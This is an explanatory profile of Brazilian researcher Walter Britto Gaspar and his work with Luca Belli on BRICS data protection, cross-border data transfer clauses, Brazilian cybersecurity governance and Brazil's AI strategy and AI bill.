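# Walter Britto Gaspar on AI, data governance and cybersecurity in the BRICS

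## Who Walter Britto Gaspar is and how the work is organised

Walter Britto Gaspar is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who writes about the law on personal data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI), mainly in Brazil and the other BRICS countries. The BRICS are an intergovernmental group that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since grown. Gaspar works at the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV), part of the Rio de Janeiro law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian higher education and research institution. Luca Belli, a professor of digital governance and regulation at the same school, directs the center. Gaspar wrote or edited most of his work on technology with Belli, so it is easy to credit one of them with the other's ideas.

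### Career

Gaspar first worked on access to medicines. From 2013 to 2016, partly while still a law student, he was national coordinator of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a non-profit that grew out of a student movement. The group wants universities to change how they patent and license medical discoveries, so that the resulting drugs reach people in low- and middle-income countries. According to Idealist's *Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM)*, the group reasons that university scientists contribute heavily to new drugs and universities profess to serve the public good, so their own members should hold them to that commitment. In 2013 Gaspar also had a grant from a Fundación Botín programme that trains Latin American students for public service.

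Gaspar earned a law degree at FGV in 2015 and a master's in public health at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) in 2017, according to his CyberBRICS staff biography, *Walter B. Gaspar*. His master's dealt with the intersection of innovation policy, intellectual property and access to medicines in Brazil. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which can keep the price of a drug high. Gaspar continued to work on the subject in 2017 as a researcher on a project of Fiocruz, Brazil's public health research foundation, and the Shuttleworth Foundation.

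He later trained in areas closer to technology law, taking specialist courses in copyright at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and in privacy with Data Privacy Brasil and CIDE in Mexico. He also took a certificate in graphic design in 2018. CyberBRICS also credits him with a book on Creative Commons, the standard licences authors use to let other people reuse their work.

He then joined CyberBRICS, the CTS-FGV project that compares digital policy across the BRICS, and CyberBRICS lists him as its manager and as a CTS-FGV researcher. His short pieces for the project's site, collected under CyberBRICS's *Walter Gaspar*, include several from the Covid-19 pandemic. One begins with a survey that found new digital tracking measures in 20 countries since the outbreak began, and discusses the conflict between state control and privacy. According to the Norwegian bookseller Akademika's author note for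 a 2025 Oxford University Press volume, he also leads the Data Regulations project at CTS-FGV and is a substitute adviser to Rio de Janeiro's municipal council for data protection and privacy.

Gaspar is almost certainly doing his doctorate at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), although his biographies disagree. BrCris' *Walter Britto Gaspar*, an entry in a Brazilian research register, names the institute and programme, placing him at UFRJ's Economics Institute in public policy, strategy and development. CyberBRICS and FGV's *Center for Technology and Society*, the project and center where he works, also give UFRJ. The Oxford author note instead gives UERJ, where he took his master's, which would explain the mix-up. The Portobello Bookshop's *Walter Britto Gaspar* carries the same note word for word, so the two booksellers are probably repeating one text from the publisher and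 count as a single source. All of these biographies describe the doctorate as still in progress.

Sources also differ on Gaspar's job title. *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Belli and Bhinder issued in August 2026 by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, lists him among its reviewers as "Professor at FGV EMAp". Earlier biographies call him a researcher, including OpenForum Europe's *Walter Britto Gaspar*, from 2023, which has "Researcher at FGV Law School". The titles can both be accurate, since he could have done research in the law school and later taught at EMAp, FGV's school of applied mathematics, which dates from 2011 according to FGV's *About the Course*. But the only source for the professorship is the reviewer credit, which gives neither a subject nor a starting date. The credit also doesn't make Gaspar a law professor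 at FGV, as Belli is.

### The institutions and the law behind the work

The BRICS matter to this research partly because of their size. In *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries*, Belli (2024) says they have 40% of the world's population and a quarter of global GDP, and he counts their people's personal data as an economic resource. By the time of the Oxford volume, the grouping had added six new members and nine partner countries, though the book's country chapters cover only the original five. In a 2024 declaration, the BRICS committed to promoting a global framework for data governance. However, the grouping has no common legislature, so any rule that binds a company or a ministry still has to come from a national legislature.

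CTS-FGV studies the legal, social and cultural effects of information technology, including internet governance, platform regulation, data protection and AI. Gaspar's work is closest to that of its Data and AI Regulations research group, which is probably what the Oxford note calls the Data Regulations project. The group meets weekly to discuss a set list of documents. It studies how digital platforms and generative AI services comply with Brazil's data protection law, and compares rules for international data transfers and approaches to governing data and AI in Latin America and the BRICS. The center says it hopes to influence companies as well as regulators, and some of its publications are openly policy proposals.

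CyberBRICS has a similar mix of description and advocacy. FGV says the project is meant to map existing rules, identify the best practices among them, and suggest policy. The project covers cybersecurity governance (in which it includes personal data), internet access, and the digitisation of government. FGV's law school in Rio sponsors it. The partners are the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, the Center for Internet and Society in New Delhi, Fudan University in Shanghai, Hong Kong University and the University of Cape Town. The project therefore has researchers in each of the five original BRICS countries who can read the law in its own language and know how officials apply it.

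The project started from a forecast that most growth in internet use over the following decade would come from Asia, Latin America and Africa, and that the next billion users would probably come from the BRICS. If the forecast is right, it is a good reason to study these countries' rules, but it has no bearing on whether the rules are good or whether five governments with such different political systems would want to bring them closer together.

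The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers, academics and campaigners discuss internet policy. It makes no binding rules. Between meetings, groups called dynamic coalitions work on particular subjects. One of them, the Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DAIG) Coalition, publishes the AI volumes that Belli and Gaspar edit. The IGF's *DAIG Activity Report 2024* dates the coalition's start to April 2023 and describes a particular focus on the Global South. The cover of *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (Belli and Gaspar, 2023) carries the words "Official Outcome", which means the volume is the official product of the coalition, not United Nations policy. Its disclaimer attributes the opinions to the authors.

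The General Data Protection Law, or LGPD after its Portuguese initials, is the Brazilian statute that most of this work comes back to. It governs the collection and use of personal data by companies and public bodies alike. Gaspar (2025), in *The Personal Data Architecture of Brazil*, explains it against the patchwork that came before:

- The Constitution of 1988 already offered *habeas data*, a legal action through which people can see and correct what public databases hold about them.
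- The consumer code obliged businesses to tell customers that they were keeping records on them and where the information came from, and to delete negative records after five years.
- The Access to Information Law, which deals with public records, gave Brazil its first legal definition of personal information: information "related to an identified or identifiable natural person".

Each of these covered one kind of database or one kind of relationship. *Habeas data* only lets people know what data is held about them and correct it, so it does little for somebody who objects to what a company is doing with accurate data. The LGPD, which Gaspar describes as fully in force from 2020, brought data protection rights under a single statute, overseen by a new regulator, the National Data Protection Authority. In 2022 a constitutional amendment made the protection of personal data a separate fundamental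 right. But the older laws remain, as do the agencies and courts that apply them. Gaspar expects disputes over jurisdiction, and thinks the authority will have to respond promptly and coordinate with the older bodies to keep the system from fragmenting again.

### Publications and who wrote what

The IGF volumes appeared more than once, so dating them takes some care. Belli and Gaspar brought *The Quest for AI Sovereignty* to the forum's October 2023 meeting in Kyoto as a draft for comment. In the session there, transcribed in Internet Governance Forum's *Can generative AI be compatible with data protection* (2023), a speaker invited additions and admitted that coverage of Africa was still thin. A revised text, Belli and Gaspar (2025), in *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, followed as a pre-print for the publisher Springer. Appel du numérique's *The Quest for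 AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* dates the Springer edition to 20 January 2026, while DCN, a network of researchers to which one of the contributors belongs, dates it to 2025. The difference may only reflect separate online and print publication dates.

The next volume also went from coalition report to book. FGV's *AI from the Global Majority* presents it as the coalition's 2024 report, and CyberBRICS's *Pre-print AI From the Global Majority* dates the Springer book to 2026. Belli announced the book in an email of 20 April, which De Silva - Mitchell (2026) forwarded to another IGF coalition in *New book*.

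The Portobello Bookshop dates the Oxford volume, *Personal Data Architectures in the BRICS Countries*, to 18 December 2025. The other two dated works are from 2024. One is the article *Data sovereignty and data transfers as fundamental elements of digital transformation* (Belli, Gaspar and Singh Jaswant, 2024). The other is a Portuguese work on data governance in the public sector, for which UNU's *Browse By Author Name* lists seven authors.

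| Date | Publication | Gaspar's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Report on Brazil's AI strategy | Co-author |
| October 2021 | Unofficial English translation of Brazil's AI bill 21/2020 | Co-translator, with Eduardo Mattos and Belli |
| 2023 | Article on AI regulation in Brazil | Co-author |
| October 2023 | *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, draft for the IGF | Co-editor, with Belli |
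| 2024 | *Governança de Dados no Setor Público* (data governance in the public sector) | One of seven authors |
| 2024 | Article on data sovereignty and data transfers in the BRICS | Second of three authors |
| 2024 | *AI from the Global Majority*, IGF report | Co-editor, with Belli |
| December 2025 | *Personal Data Architectures in the BRICS Countries* (Oxford University Press) | Co-editor, with Belli; sole author of the chapter on Brazil; co-author of the closing chapter |
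| January 2026 | *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (Springer) | Co-editor, with Belli |
| April 2026 | *AI from the Global Majority* (Springer) | Co-editor, and co-author of the opening chapter, with Belli |
| August 2026 | *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* | Reviewer |

The right-hand column shows whose view a given passage expresses. The Oxford volume has both editors' names on its cover, but Gaspar alone wrote the chapter on Brazil, so the worry about overlapping regulators is his. Belli wrote the opening chapter, Belli (2025), in *Understanding the BRICS countries, their digital cooperation, and their emerging data protection*. He based it largely on an earlier article he wrote with Danilo Doneda, and he thanks Gaspar and five other people for their input. The chapters on the other four countries have their own authors, so an assessment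 of India's data protection law in that book, for example, is Smriti Parsheera's, not Gaspar's.

The pre-print of the closing chapter, on how data might move between the five countries, is *Building Bridges to Foster Sustainable Data Flows Amongst the BRICS Countries* (Gaspar and Belli, 2025), with Gaspar as first author. Akademika's table of contents for the printed book gives the chapter a new title and lists Belli, Gaspar and Pablo Palazzi as its authors. The chapter's proposals are therefore Gaspar and Belli's joint work, and Palazzi shares responsibility for the printed version.

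The editors of the IGF volumes are even further removed from what the chapters argue. They choose contributions and try to improve them, and may well publish a chapter because they think its argument deserves a hearing. In *The Quest for AI Sovereignty*, Nicola Palladino of the University of Salerno examines how the European Union's AI Act holds people to account. The verdict in the chapter's pointed title, "The Blind Watcher", is Palladino's own. Belli and Gaspar, who edited *AI from the Global Majority*, wrote its opening chapter together, but Belli alone wrote the next one, on AI and information security in Brazil.

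AI sovereignty, a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems while keeping control over them, is the idea most likely to be credited to the wrong person. The term is Belli's, as is the accompanying list of eight "Key AI Sovereignty Enablers". Gaspar co-edited a volume with the phrase in its title. When Belli and Bhinder extended the list to twelve in 2026, he was one of eight reviewers, who comment on a draft but are not responsible for its conclusions. He did, however, co-write the 2024 article on data sovereignty with Belli and Singh Jaswant. Data sovereignty is the capacity to understand how and by whom data are processed, to process data oneself and to regulate the processing.

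## Rules for personal data and cybersecurity across the BRICS

### Data sovereignty

Gaspar's comparative work starts from the concept of data sovereignty, the capacity to understand, carry out and regulate data processing. In the 2024 article, Belli and colleagues add that whoever has that capacity retains "self-determination and control".

"Self-determination" has two meanings here. In 1983 the German Constitutional Court recognised a right of individuals to decide who may know and use information about them, and Brazil later wrote this "informational self-determination" into the LGPD. The older meaning, in the United Nations Charter, is the right of a people to choose its own political and economic course. Gaspar and his co-authors want data sovereignty to cover both, but a government that can read its citizens' records at will gains control at their expense. They therefore limit the concept.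 Governments may steer data towards national development and should give individuals control over their own data, but unchecked state access doesn't count as legitimate data sovereignty. The limit is sensible, but it means that nobody can measure data sovereignty on a single scale, because a state can have a great deal of control while its citizens have very little.

Brazilian scholars have also made an economic point since the 1980s, that companies collect information in countries like Brazil while the innovation, jobs and taxable income appear where those companies have their headquarters. One response is data localisation, a legal duty to store data on servers inside the country. Belli and colleagues have reservations about it because storage creates no industry without investment and a strategy, foreign agencies can still break into domestic networks, and data held in one place may be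 easier to attack. Localisation also makes domestic surveillance easier where the rules on government access are loose.

Restricting data flows can also be expensive. The authors cite a 2021 estimate by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, that open data flows for connected devices could raise GDP by up to 0.5% in Brazil and 2.6% in South Africa. These are upper bounds from an industry that gains from open flows, so they are weak evidence of the benefit's size. But the authors' conclusion doesn't depend on them. They want the BRICS countries to make their laws compatible enough for data to move under agreed protections, which they call legal interoperability.

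### What the five laws have in common

In the closing chapter of the Oxford volume, Gaspar and Belli argue that the five original members already have a "shared data protection skeleton". All five define personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. Their laws share principles such as consent, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose stated) and data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary). People can see and correct their data, withdraw consent, and have a company delete data it processed with their consent. Companies must keep the data secure and tell people what they are doing with it.

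Data protection laws across the BRICS differ more in their terms than in the duties they impose. The organisation that decides why and how to process data is a "controller" in Brazil, a "responsible party" in South Africa, a "personal information handler" in China and a "data fiduciary" in India, which chose its term to stress a duty of care towards the individual. Russia uses "operator" both for this organisation and for a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions.

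Some differences between the laws are more substantial. South African law protects information about companies and non-profits as well as people. Special protection for children's data ends at 12 in Brazil, 14 in China and 18 in India. The regulators differ most. South Africa's is independent, Brazil's still depends on the Ministry of Justice for its budget, and the Russian and Chinese regulators are part of the government. India had not yet set up its Data Protection Board when the paper was written. Because the laws share a basic structure, lawyers in the five countries could probably agree on the wording of a contract, but a person might not get the same help in each country if a company broke it.

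### Storing data at home and sending them abroad

The laws differ more on how data may cross borders. The table shows these rules as Gaspar and Belli describe them, with sources up to late 2024. The entries on China and South Africa also draw on the 2024 article by Belli and colleagues.

| Country | Duty to store data at home | Rules for sending data abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | None in the LGPD | Allowed on listed grounds, including consent, standard clauses and international agreements |
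| Russia | Russian citizens' data, since September 2015 | Allowed on further conditions; the regulator lists countries with adequate protection |
| India | Certain sectors only, including payments and insurance | Allowed unless the government restricts it |
| China | State bodies, critical infrastructure, and holders of personal data above a set volume | Usually consent, plus a security assessment, a certification or the official standard contract |
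| South Africa | None in the data protection law; a 2024 policy covers government data bearing on national security | Allowed on listed grounds, including consent and standard clauses |

The entry for China differs from the chapter, in which Gaspar and Belli write that China's Personal Information Protection Law keeps all personal data in the country unless the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides otherwise. That is too broad. In the 2024 article, Belli and colleagues make the same general statement, but then cite Article 40 of the law for a narrower duty, which covers critical information and personal data above a volume set by the authorities. Article 36 separately requires state bodies to store personal data in China, which would be redundant if everyone already had to. A small Chinese retailer can therefore probably keep its customer list on a foreign server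 if it meets the conditions for exporting data. This correction helps Gaspar and Belli's case, because it means a contract could be enough for more Chinese companies.

Russia is more permissive about data transfers than its localisation rule suggests. It treats every party to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, as having adequate protection. It also recognises several African countries, including South Africa, that the European Commission has never approved. India moved from a strict approach to a liberal one. A 2021 draft would have required companies to keep at least one copy of personal data in the country, but the 2023 Act dropped this requirement.

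### Four routes to compatible rules

Gaspar and Belli compare four ways of connecting these systems:

- Governments could negotiate a treaty that sets common standards and binds every country that joins.
- Regulators could issue mutual adequacy decisions, each finding that another country's law protects data about as well as its own.
- Regulators could approve model contractual clauses, which the sender and receiver of data then put into their contract.
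- Regulators could recognise each other's approvals of binding corporate rules, the internal data policies of multinational companies.

Gaspar and his co-authors think a BRICS treaty is highly unlikely for now and doubt that the members could coordinate their adequacy decisions at all. Their doubt is reasonable given the number of decisions needed. Each decision covers transfers in only one direction, so covering every pair of members would take 20 decisions among five countries and 110 among eleven. No official body brings the BRICS data protection regulators together, and a regulator that values independence would have trouble approving a system run by a ministry. Corporate rules are easier to adopt but don't cover transfers between unrelated companies.

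The remaining option is model clauses, which companies can sign without waiting for parliaments and regulators can update without a new treaty. Four of the five original members accept them as a basis for transfers. Russia does not, but it allows transfers needed to perform a contract, so the proposed solution is to put the clauses into a contract that the individual explicitly accepts. This looks like the weakest part of the legal argument, because every customer would have to agree to what was an arrangement between companies, and Russian citizens' data would still have to be stored in Russia.

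The chapter may also be too pessimistic about treaties, since it credits the BRICS with proposing and brokering the United Nations convention against cybercrime. But governments agree more readily to help each other catch criminals than to limit their own access to data, so the convention is only limited evidence that they would accept a treaty restricting that access.

### What the proposed clauses say

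The chapter's annex contains 27 model clauses. They call the company sending the data the exporter and the company receiving them the importer. These provisions do most of the work:

- People whose data the companies transfer can enforce the safeguards although they never signed the contract (clause 7), and can sue either company in the country where they live (clause 26).
- The importer may use the data only for the purposes written into the contract, with exceptions for legal claims and for protecting the person's vital interests (clause 9). It must erase or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them (clause 12).
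- After a data breach, the importer must tell the exporter, within 72 hours where feasible. The exporter alerts its regulator if the breach may seriously affect people's rights (clause 13).
- The importer may pass data on only in five situations, for example when the new recipient signs an equivalent contract. Consent is the last resort (clause 15).
- The importer must deal with people's requests within a month, or up to three months in complex cases (clause 18).
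- The exporter's law governs the contract (clause 25), and the importer submits to the exporter's regulator (clause 21). If both companies are responsible for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from either (clause 20).
- Both companies warrant that they know of no law or practice in the importer's country that would stop the importer from complying (clause 22). If a public authority there demands data, the importer must check that the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and hand over no more than necessary (clause 23).

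Signing the clauses doesn't release the exporter from its own country's law (clause 3). A company required to store data in its home country must still do so, and a Chinese exporter would still need China's official contract unless the Chinese regulator accepted the BRICS version.

### An illustration: a Brazilian shop and an Indian processor

Suppose a Brazilian online shop sends customers' names, addresses and order histories to an Indian company that answers its support calls. The shop is the controller because it decides how to use the data, and the Indian company is its processor. India generally doesn't restrict transfers, so the main obstacle is Brazil's rules.

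| Route | What has to happen first | What the shop then does |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Brazil and India negotiate and ratify one | Follows the common rules |
| Adequacy | Brazil recognises India's law as protective enough | Sends the data with no special transfer contract |
| Model clauses | Brazil's data protection authority approves the text | Signs with the Indian company and fills in the annexes on purpose and security |
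| Corporate rules | Regulators recognise one group's internal policy | Can use this route only if both companies belong to that group |

The shop could instead ask every customer for consent. That needs no agreement between governments, but it fails for each customer who refuses or later changes their mind.

With the clauses in place, a customer in Recife could sue the Indian company in a Brazilian court. Brazil's regulator could audit the company because it had agreed to this by contract. If hackers stole the records, the shop would normally hear about it within three days. An ordinary outsourcing contract might include some of this, but it would rarely give the customer a claim of their own.

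The clauses as drafted don't fit the example. The annex is titled as covering transfers to a "controller/processor", but it defines a data importer as a controller, which the Indian support company isn't. Clause 16 mentions processors, but only those working for the importer. The shop can't rewrite the definition, because under clause 3 the safeguards depend on leaving the text unmodified. Gaspar and Belli note that existing models have separate versions for different pairs of parties, and their annex needs a second version for transfers to processors.

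The pre-print is also missing two paragraphs. Clauses 23 and 24 refer to paragraphs 22.5 and 22.6, but clause 22 ends at 22.4. The references suggest that the missing paragraphs dealt with an importer that can no longer comply, which is when the exporter most needs instructions. The pre-print presents the clauses as something companies could readily use, but they are better described as a good first draft.

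### Government access and the new members

Contracts between companies do not bind the police or the intelligence services, and Gaspar and Belli describe how much access BRICS governments have to data. Russia's Federal Security Service can access stored data without telling the person concerned. China's security laws use broad terms such as "public security" and are subject to little independent oversight. India's central government can exempt any state agency from the 2023 Act on grounds such as sovereignty or public order. Brazil's LGPD does not cover public security or criminal investigation. Congress has not passed the separate law meant to cover them, although other statutes require judicial authorisation in many cases. South Africa's Constitutional Court found the country's interception law unconstitutional.

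This makes clause 22 hard to sign honestly for a transfer to Russia, because an exporter that has read the paper's own account of the country could hardly warrant that it has no reason to expect trouble there. The duty to report government demands applies only as far as the importer's domestic law allows, so it fails where secrecy is strictest. The clauses can still usefully protect people against careless or dishonest companies, and they make the importer document its legal assessment of each demand. But they are much more convincing for a transfer between Brazil and South Africa than for one to Russia.

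Enlargement makes a single text even harder to achieve. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia accept standard clauses as a safeguard, so the proposal suits them. Egypt requires both a licence from its regulator and equivalent protection abroad, and a contract cannot replace either. Iran has only a draft law, which would keep citizens' data in the country or in approved foreign data centres. The chapter is inconsistent on the United Arab Emirates. According to one passage, contracts cannot safeguard transfers to unapproved countries, but according to a later one, agreements with foreign companies can permit transfers. Anyone adapting the clauses for the Emirates would first have to establish which is correct.

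In their Kazan Declaration of October 2024, BRICS leaders endorsed a global framework that would cover cross-border data flows and make national rules interoperable, but paragraph 71, which Gaspar and Belli quote, does not specify a legal instrument. Gaspar and Belli propose a BRICS working group on data governance, where regulators would meet regularly and could agree on shared principles, starting from a list of 17 that the two offer, and then on clauses. The existing working groups on e-commerce and on information security could also put the clauses forward, and Gaspar and Belli think both already have the mandate. A full BRICS framework would come after these steps, if at all.

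### Cybersecurity in Brazil

These protections are worth little if intruders can steal the data. Cybersecurity is one dimension of data sovereignty in the 2024 article, and Belli also counts it among the eight enablers of AI sovereignty. The fullest treatment Gaspar co-wrote is a Portuguese-language study by eight researchers, Belli, Franqueira and colleagues (2023), in *Cibersegurança*. Gaspar is listed last, and the book doesn't attribute its proposals to individual authors.

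Belli and colleagues argue that Brazil's many cybersecurity rules did not form a coherent system. The central bank and the regulators of telecommunications, electricity, aviation, insurance and securities had each written their own. The national information security policy of 2018 applied to the federal administration, and the cybersecurity strategy that followed was due to expire at the end of 2023. The only coordinating body was a committee made up entirely of public bodies, although the policy's principles called for cooperation with business, universities and civil society. Belli and colleagues also object that the rules had a military slant, ignored the LGPD, and put protecting information and systems ahead of protecting people.

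A review of legal texts can show that the rules don't fit together. It can't show how many attacks a better-coordinated system would have stopped, and the study gives no estimate. Still, the remedy follows fairly naturally from the diagnosis. The authors drafted a law of 17 articles, deliberately short so that public debate could fill in the detail:

- An independent National Cybersecurity Agency would set minimum standards, supervise compliance and impose penalties.
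- A committee drawn from regulators, companies, universities and social movements would analyse threats every year and develop strategies against them.
- A national network of research and technical bodies would spread good practice and identify urgent research.
- "Cybersecurity agents", the people or organisations responsible for applying the standards, would have to test their defences, train staff and report serious incidents to the agency within two days.
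- The government would certify digital technologies, and regulations would define when "strategic data", meaning information about how critical infrastructure works, must stay in Brazil.

The last item is a much more selective use of localisation than Russia's, but other parts of the draft need work. It doesn't specify whether the two days run from the attack or from its discovery, and many organisations discover intrusions late. It also calls for an independent agency that includes representatives of the private sector, which the agency would supervise. An advisory committee can include industry without much risk, but a regulator that does so needs rules on conflicts of interest, which the draft lacks. The paper separately suggests studying tax incentives for companies that invest in security, while warning about the cost to public funds.

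Brazil has since adopted part of this design. It enacted its first national cybersecurity policy in 2023 and set up a National Cybersecurity Committee (CNCiber). According to IT Section's *Por que o Comitê Nacional de Cibersegurança é essencial para o Brasil* (2024), the committee includes federal bodies and civil society specialists, which partly answers the complaint about a government-only committee. But *Qual é o futuro da governança de cibersegurança no Brasil?* (2024), by Goldoni, Rodrigues and Medeiros, finds that the policy lacks direct tools for dealing with the problems it inherited, including a large and disconnected set of documents. These researchers were outside the group that made the 2023 diagnosis, but their finding is close to it.

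It is harder to say how much the study influenced the government. The base proposal for the policy, on gov.br, states that it agrees with diagnoses by several institutions, including the Senate, the federal audit court and FGV. FGV is a large institution, so the mention may refer to other work there. A more suggestive parallel appears in CNCiber's *Minuta da Lei Geral de Cibersegurança*, a draft general law that would create a National Cybersecurity System. It defines "cybersecurity agent" in nearly the same way as the 2023 text, then separates agents who must comply from those who volunteer. The drafters may have taken the term from the study or from elsewhere.

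The general law was still a draft in May 2026, when Dutra (2026) warned in *Nota técnica* that parts of it could create legal uncertainty, weaken the protection of rights, and overlap with the LGPD, Brazil's internet law and the country's established arrangements for internet governance. The 2023 authors wanted a general law partly to end that sort of fragmentation, but a badly drafted one could add to it.

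## Brazil's AI strategy and AI bills

Brazil's AI policy began with the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA, from its Portuguese initials), which the science ministry adopted in April 2021 while Congress was considering its first major AI bill. Gaspar and Yasmin Curzi, a fellow researcher at CTS-FGV, criticised the strategy and then, with Belli, criticised both the strategy and the bill.

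### The 2021 strategy

From December 2019 to March 2020, the ministry consulted the public on a draft strategy. People posted 908 contributions on a government website and sent another 12 to the ministry. The final strategy lists 73 actions under nine headings, from legislation and education to public security.

Gaspar and Curzi published their response in May 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil Still Lacks a Strategy*. In the abridged version, *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, they describe EBIA as closer to a letter of intent than a plan. EBIA doesn't specify who will carry out its actions, by when, or how anyone will measure success. Their later article with Belli adds that it has no budget. One of its actions is to keep technology specialists in Brazil, with no indication of how. The government had done better with its earlier digital transformation strategy,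 which had measurable benchmarks, and its Internet of Things plan, which had a body to manage it.

Gaspar and Curzi also think the ministry wasted much of the consultation. EBIA promises to encourage transparency in general terms, although Brasscom, a technology industry association, had pointed the ministry to a Singaporean framework that turns such principles into good practices.

Their most specific complaint, about policing, is that EBIA cites a study of facial recognition by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, without clearly reporting its conclusion that video surveillance does little to reduce crime. The strategy acknowledges the risk of discrimination but still supports the technology and leaves the safeguards to unnamed "regulatory bodies".

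Some of this criticism was premature. The ordinance creating EBIA required the ministry to set up governance bodies, and a governance committee first met in the month the report appeared. The missing targets are harder to excuse, because without them nobody can judge whether an action like "stimulating" transparency has worked. A separate national plan, the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), followed four years later.

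### The "anti-Collingridge" argument

In *AI Regulation in Brazil*, Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) extend the criticism to Brazil's whole approach to AI. *Computer Law & Security Review* published the article in 2023.

They start from the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. A government that regulates a new technology early can still shape it, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. If the government waits, it learns about the harm, but by then people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. For example, a city can easily refuse facial recognition before it buys cameras, but at that point it has little evidence about how well they work. Five years later it has the evidence, but refusing is harder because it has bought the cameras and signed contracts, and its police are used to the system.

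Regulating a technology early normally means knowing less about it but having more influence over it. Belli and colleagues argue that Brazil was getting neither knowledge nor influence, because policymakers made little effort to learn about AI's effects and then proposed rules too weak to change its development. They call this "anti-Collingridge logic", a slightly misleading name, since nothing in the Brazilian case contradicts the Collingridge dilemma.

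Part of their evidence is the EBIA consultation. The contrast between detailed contributions and a vague final text is suggestive, but the authors don't count how many suggestions the ministry adopted. They also have a stake in the matter, because CTS-FGV had proposed an independent regulator that could review and license algorithmic decision systems, and the ministry didn't take up the idea. Other contributors had asked for a regulator too, however, so the criticism reflects more than the center's own disappointment.

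The governance committee could have made up for the consultation's shortcomings. Belli and colleagues used the attendance lists from its first four meetings to sort participants by the interests they represent. For example, they class the national industry confederation as a private-sector association, although it is legally a non-profit. At the first meeting, 34 people (42%) came from government and 20 (25%) from private-sector associations, together two thirds of those present. Counting each institution only once lowers their combined share to 61%.

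The committee met in private, the ministry didn't explain its choice of guests, and the authors got no reply when they asked to attend. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) was absent until the fourth meeting. It was also absent from the working group on legislation and ethics, which met twice in 2021 and produced nothing concrete. Attendance doesn't prove influence over decisions, but the secrecy is a fair complaint in a country whose Internet Steering Committee is a well-known model of cooperation between government, business, academics and civil society.

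### What was wrong with PL 21/2020

The rest of the evidence comes from the bill itself, PL 21/2020. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced it in February 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed it in September 2021 under a fast-track procedure. It has ten articles, while the European Union's draft AI Act had 85 at the time. The table is based on CyberBRICS's *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020*.

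| Provision | What the Chamber passed | Objection by Belli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | One set of principles for all AI | Could burden small developers while asking too little of AI in hospitals or the military |
| Articles 3 and 4 | Aims and foundations of AI policy | Don't match EBIA or the OECD's AI principles, and neglect matters such as protecting children |
| Article 5, III | Non-discrimination means to "mitigate the possibility" of unlawful discriminatory use | The LGPD prohibits such use of personal data outright |
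| Article 5, V(c) | People can learn a system's general criteria where there may be considerable risk to fundamental rights | The LGPD gives this right for any fully automated decision that affects a person's interests |
| Article 6, VI | Liability rules must normally require fault | Victims would have to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't examine |
| Articles 6 and 8 | Existing regulators write rules for their own sectors | No body has the staff and money to regulate AI |

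The conflict with the LGPD is real but less certain than the authors suggest. Article 4 lists harmony with the LGPD among the bill's foundations, and the transparency rule applies "unless otherwise provided by law". A court could have relied on either provision to preserve the wider right, but only if someone had sued. The LGPD also covers only personal data, so the bill's weaker rule might have been the only one available for a model that uses general statistics to rank neighbourhoods for public investment.

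The conflict with consumer law is smaller. Early drafts applied fault-based liability generally, but after criticism at public hearings the deputies added a paragraph making companies liable to consumers regardless of fault, a change Belli and colleagues acknowledge. The bill still limited each company's liability to its "effective participation" in the harm, which may be narrower than the consumer code's rule that suppliers are jointly liable. Someone who isn't a consumer, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software, would have had to prove that the developer or employer was at fault. Belli and colleagues compare this to what Roman jurists called *probatio diabolica*, an impossible proof.

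Other reviewers had similar concerns. ICNL (2022), an organisation that works on civil society law, reviewed the bills before the Senate and found so few transparency duties that it would be very difficult to tell when an AI system broke the law. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the law should leave providers no way to escape a duty to avoid discriminatory uses.

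CHRGJ, a human rights center at New York University, describes how the consumer group IDEC had already used existing law to sue Via Quatro, the operator of a São Paulo metro line, for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without informed consent. The company had to pay R$500,000. A new AI law that weakened such protection could leave people worse off than having no AI law.

### Lessons from data protection

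Belli and colleagues argue from the experience of the LGPD that passing a law is only the start of regulation. The ANPD dates from November 2020. By mid-2022 it had grown from 36 staff to 72, most of them on loan from other public bodies, and it still had many LGPD rules to write. Its employees told the authors informally that only two or three of the staff had a technical background.

The LGPD entitles people to "clear and adequate information" about the criteria behind an automated decision, but the ANPD hadn't explained how a company should provide this when a system uses a vast number of variables. Compliance with simpler duties was also poor. In a 2021 survey, fewer than half of healthcare providers complied with the law. Under PL 21/2020, the ANPD, a small authority, would probably have had to handle both AI and personal data largely by itself.

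The article proposes several remedies:

- Congress should hold more hearings with a wider range of people and set up an expert group drawn from different sectors. The authors praise the consultation by a Senate commission of jurists in 2022, but note criticism that it consisted entirely of lawyers and had no black members.
- The AI law, the LGPD and EBIA should use compatible principles, concepts and measures.
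- The government should name the bodies responsible for each task and fund them.
- Liability should vary with the use of the system, its risk and autonomy, each company's role, and how vulnerable the user is.

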